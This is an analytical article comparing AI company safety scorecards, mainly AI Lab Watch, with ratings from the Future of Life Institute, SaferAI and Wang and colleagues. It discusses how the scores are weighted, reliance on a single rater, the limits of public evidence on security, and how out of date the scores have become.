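Some readers may care more about whether a company is ready for the dangers than about its published research and test results. If only scheming, misuse, security and planning count, with their relative weights unchanged, Google DeepMind passes Anthropic by 8.5% to 7.3%. That lead comes from Google DeepMind's planning score. Without planning, Anthropic is slightly ahead again, at 6.4% to 6.1%.

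Anthropic's first place is otherwise hard to overturn. Google DeepMind's largest lead over Anthropic is in planning, and that category's weight would have to rise from 6% to about 43%, with the other weights shrinking in proportion, for the two companies to tie. Second place is much less secure. OpenAI would tie with Google DeepMind if risk information sharing counted for about 17% instead of 8%, and a reader who values openness about risks could easily choose that weight.

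## How far can the scores be trusted?

Stein-Perlman stated his reservations beneath the scores on the front page of AI Lab Watch. He wrote that the weights and the scores on particular criteria were "largely judgment calls", that the criteria were not exhaustive, and that some important variables were hard to measure. He added, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", referring to his descriptions of what companies should do and his notes on what each one was doing.

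Other people who have tried to grade AI companies list similar problems. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), an academic proposal for grading companies' safety policies, warns that grading takes a lot of judgment, which may limit how many people could do it credibly. Its criteria are also probably incomplete, and they are unweighted, though unlikely to be equally important. Without weights, readers still have to judge how much each grade matters.

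### The dispute over the percentages

Stein-Perlman announced the second scorecard in May 2025 and said he did not feel great about the numbers. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic asked why the website had so many of them, and said it seemed much more focused on scores than on information. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He knew of no design that would play them down and still preserve their value, and he said more conservative alternatives would leave out a lot of real information.

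A commenter called habryka, who had done some of the design, said that without the numbers readers would face "a huge amount of prose". He used the table to find the interesting parts, usually where companies' scores differed most or where a score was very high or very low. This is a good defence of the scores in individual cells, because readers can use them to find the notes worth reading. It is a weaker defence of the overall score, which doesn't point readers to any particular notes and is the figure people are most likely to quote.

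Another commenter, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown but asked Stein-Perlman to drop the percentages, calling it silly to base a score on guesswork. When other readers disagreed, Lindström asked them what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, but nobody answered.

A score of 37% means that a company earned 37% of the available points after weighting. Many different mixtures of good and bad practice would produce the same score, and it doesn't estimate how likely the company is to cause a catastrophe. The front page of AI Lab Watch doesn't explain what 0% and 100% represent in practice, whereas SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, defined both. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% on a SaferAI criterion means that a company's safety framework doesn't mention the practice, and 100% means exemplary implementation.

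The percentages also look more precise than they are. Stein-Perlman's table separates a 3% from a 5%, but even the academic rubric's six quality tiers are hard to tell apart, according to its list of limitations.

### Security

Some variables, such as security, are hard to measure. Stein-Perlman shared Hendrycks's impression that Google protects its systems better than OpenAI and Anthropic do, but he knew of no objective criterion, based on public information, that would capture the difference. He said he had put disclaimers about this in four to six places, including the homepage, and was "extremely interested" in suggestions.

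The one concrete suggestion in the thread was Yubikeys, small hardware keys that staff use to log in. A commenter said that Google used them and that other places didn't do so reliably. He was unsure what a good checklist would look like but thought somebody might be able to write one. A criterion for hardware keys would be easy to state but would cover very little of the problem, since a company could give everyone a key and still fail to notice an employee copying its model weights.

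Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did use a checklist. They looked for public evidence of three things: cybersecurity practices for model weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three, while eleven of the sixteen companies met none. Google scored below the leading three but was not among those eleven, so it must have met one.

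A second group of researchers, using a more explicit method, also placed Google below OpenAI and Anthropic. Either Hendrycks was wrong about Google, or the public record is a poor guide to security no matter who reads it. The second explanation seems more likely because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, companies have a reason to keep their defences secret.

Which company is best protected today hardly affected the 2025 ranking. The scorecard largely avoided the dispute by scoring companies on their preparation for attacks by the most capable states. Google DeepMind came first in that category, but its lead over Anthropic was worth only about a quarter of a point in the total.

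The gap in public evidence matters more than it used to. By August 2025, Stein-Perlman reported, companies were relying on security to stop extremists from stealing models that might help them make biological weapons. Outsiders sometimes learn about security only when it fails. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), a leak involving Anthropic's Mythos model suggested that the company's security was too weak to safeguard dangerous capabilities. Companies with no known leaks may have better security or may just have been lucky.

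### Disclosure and practice

The same problem affects any score that relies on public information. Wang and colleagues gave a company one point for an indicator if they found enough public documentation, and zero if they did not. A zero could mean that the company did nothing, or that it did the work but didn't publish enough about it. A company could also earn a point by describing a practice that it follows badly or not at all.

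How much a company's silence distorts its score depends on the category. Under risk information sharing, disclosure is the practice being scored, so a company that discloses nothing deserves its low score. The same is true of much of the category for boosting safety research, since unpublished research doesn't help other developers. But Google DeepMind's 4% for misuse prevention could mean either that its safeguards were weak or that it hadn't described them.

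There is a case for marking such a company down anyway, because the public can't rely on safeguards that nobody outside the company can examine. Wang and colleagues also point out that this kind of rule lets companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. The rule gives them a reason to publish more, but the resulting score measures the safety work a company has shown, which may differ from what it has done.

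A company can also raise its score by responding to the rater. Anthropic gained three points on the first scorecard after sending corrections, though its practices may not have changed.

Scoring methods may also put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) warns that its method favours self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China's existing regulations give companies less reason to regulate themselves. Language barriers may also have hidden some evidence. The same problems may affect AI Lab Watch's 1% score for DeepSeek.

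### Ranking first and being safe enough

A commenter on the 2024 launch announcement hoped that people would use the scorecard to measure relative responsibility and not confuse it with absolute responsibility. He wrote that a company could rank first and still pose a risk that reasonable people would find unacceptable. As he understood it, the site compared companies that were already building powerful AI and took no position on whether anyone should.

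Even a high score would not mean that a company is safe. The overall score is an average, so strong research can offset weak protection against scheming, even though a single serious failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The criteria are also incomplete, so a company that scored 100% could still have neglected something important.

The low scores are evidence about the industry as a whole. A company that matched the best score in every category in September 2025 would have reached only about 30%, two points above Anthropic. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made a similar calculation for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, using individual criteria. They found that a company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on each criterion would score 51%, against a median of 18%. By their standard, companies could improve a lot by copying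 one another but would still fall far short of full marks.

### Relying on one rater

Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much scores depend on who assigns them. Two of them independently answered yes or no for 480 combinations of company and indicator. Even with detailed criteria, they initially agreed on only 363 (75.6%), and the whole team then discussed the rest.

Stein-Perlman had no second scorer, so AI Lab Watch has no comparable figure. One reader complained that the site gave no personal information about him or his credentials and no strong reason to trust it. A single rater's views about which dangers matter can also push many scores in the same direction, and checking each score for factual mistakes would not reveal this.

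Grading by panel also has problems. The Future of Life Institute had six experts grade companies in 2025, but not every expert graded every area, and each could choose how to weight the indicators within an area. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see where the experts disagreed. Stein-Perlman at least applied one person's standard to every company, and readers could open a cell and dispute what they found there.

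SaferAI's approach has some of the advantages of both. For each of 780 combinations of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements. They still list subjective judgment as a limitation.

### How other ratings compare

Three other ratings from about the same time used different methods:

- The Future of Life Institute's panel gave letter grades in six areas, using public evidence and a survey that three of the seven companies answered.
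- SaferAI scored companies' published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.
- Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what companies had published by the end of 2024.

| Company | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Wang and colleagues |
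|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | C+ (2.64) | 35% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 17% | C (2.10) | 33% | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | C- (1.76) | 20% | 77% (Google) |
| Meta | 5% | D (1.06) | 22% | 67% |
| xAI | 3% | D (1.23) | 18% | not rated |

All but the White House study put Anthropic first. In that study, OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24 and Google 23, so a single changed answer could have produced a tie for first place. The commitments also covered matters far from extreme risk, such as watermarking. Some companies got full marks for watermarking because they made no audio or image models, so the commitment didn't apply to them.

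The three ratings' agreement about Anthropic is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The institute used SaferAI's analysis of safety frameworks and Stein-Perlman's tracker of safety research, so the ratings share some material. All three also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that publishes a lot will tend to do well in each.

The ratings differ on second place. The institute and SaferAI put OpenAI above Google DeepMind, while Stein-Perlman did the reverse. Much of this difference seems to come from the ratings covering different subjects. Three of the institute's areas, risk assessment, existential safety and information sharing, roughly match the subjects of AI Lab Watch. Converting the grades in those three to numbers gives Google DeepMind an average of 1.8 and OpenAI 1.67, which is Stein-Perlman's order. OpenAI's lead in the institute's rating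 comes from the other three areas, current harms, governance and safety frameworks. But the order depends on which areas are counted as a match, since adding safety frameworks puts OpenAI back ahead, by 1.75 to 1.68.

SaferAI's assessment was narrower, since it rated what companies had written in their frameworks. Google DeepMind objected that this left out some of its safety work. Meta scored very differently under the two approaches. In the criterion scores published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Meta's framework leads on risk identification with 33%, against 28% for Anthropic and 17% for Google DeepMind. That same month, Stein-Perlman gave Meta 1% for risk assessment after looking at the tests companies had run.

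The scores still depend partly on judgment, because someone has to choose the questions and the weights. Stein-Perlman gave research more weight than information sharing, which favoured Google DeepMind. Swapping those two weights would have cut its lead over OpenAI in the July scores from about 3.6 points to 1.3, but it would still have come second.

### What the freeze means for a reader now

When Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the website, he wrote that he might return to it or hand it to someone else. The scores are now more than a year old and don't reflect how the companies have changed since.

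The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rated companies more recently, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic led with a C+ (2.66). OpenAI followed with 2.28, which appears as a C in the table of grades and a C+ in the text, and Google DeepMind got a C (2.01). Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index did not include Microsoft, which Stein-Perlman had rated.

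The order of the top three is the same as in the institute's 2025 index, but their conduct has changed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, and now makes a pause depend partly on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Both are relevant to the scheming category, where Stein-Perlman had given the company 8%.

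Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh between the institute's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. On AI Lab Watch, the two companies remain about a point apart.

The weights are also dated, because they reflect Stein-Perlman's priorities in 2025, when he thought companies did not yet need the strongest security. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and companies were restricting models they considered too dangerous for ordinary release. Someone setting them today might well give more weight to security and misuse.

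His notes have stayed useful longer than his total scores. The institute still used his tracker of safety research for its 2026 index, after adding newer research and companies he had not covered.
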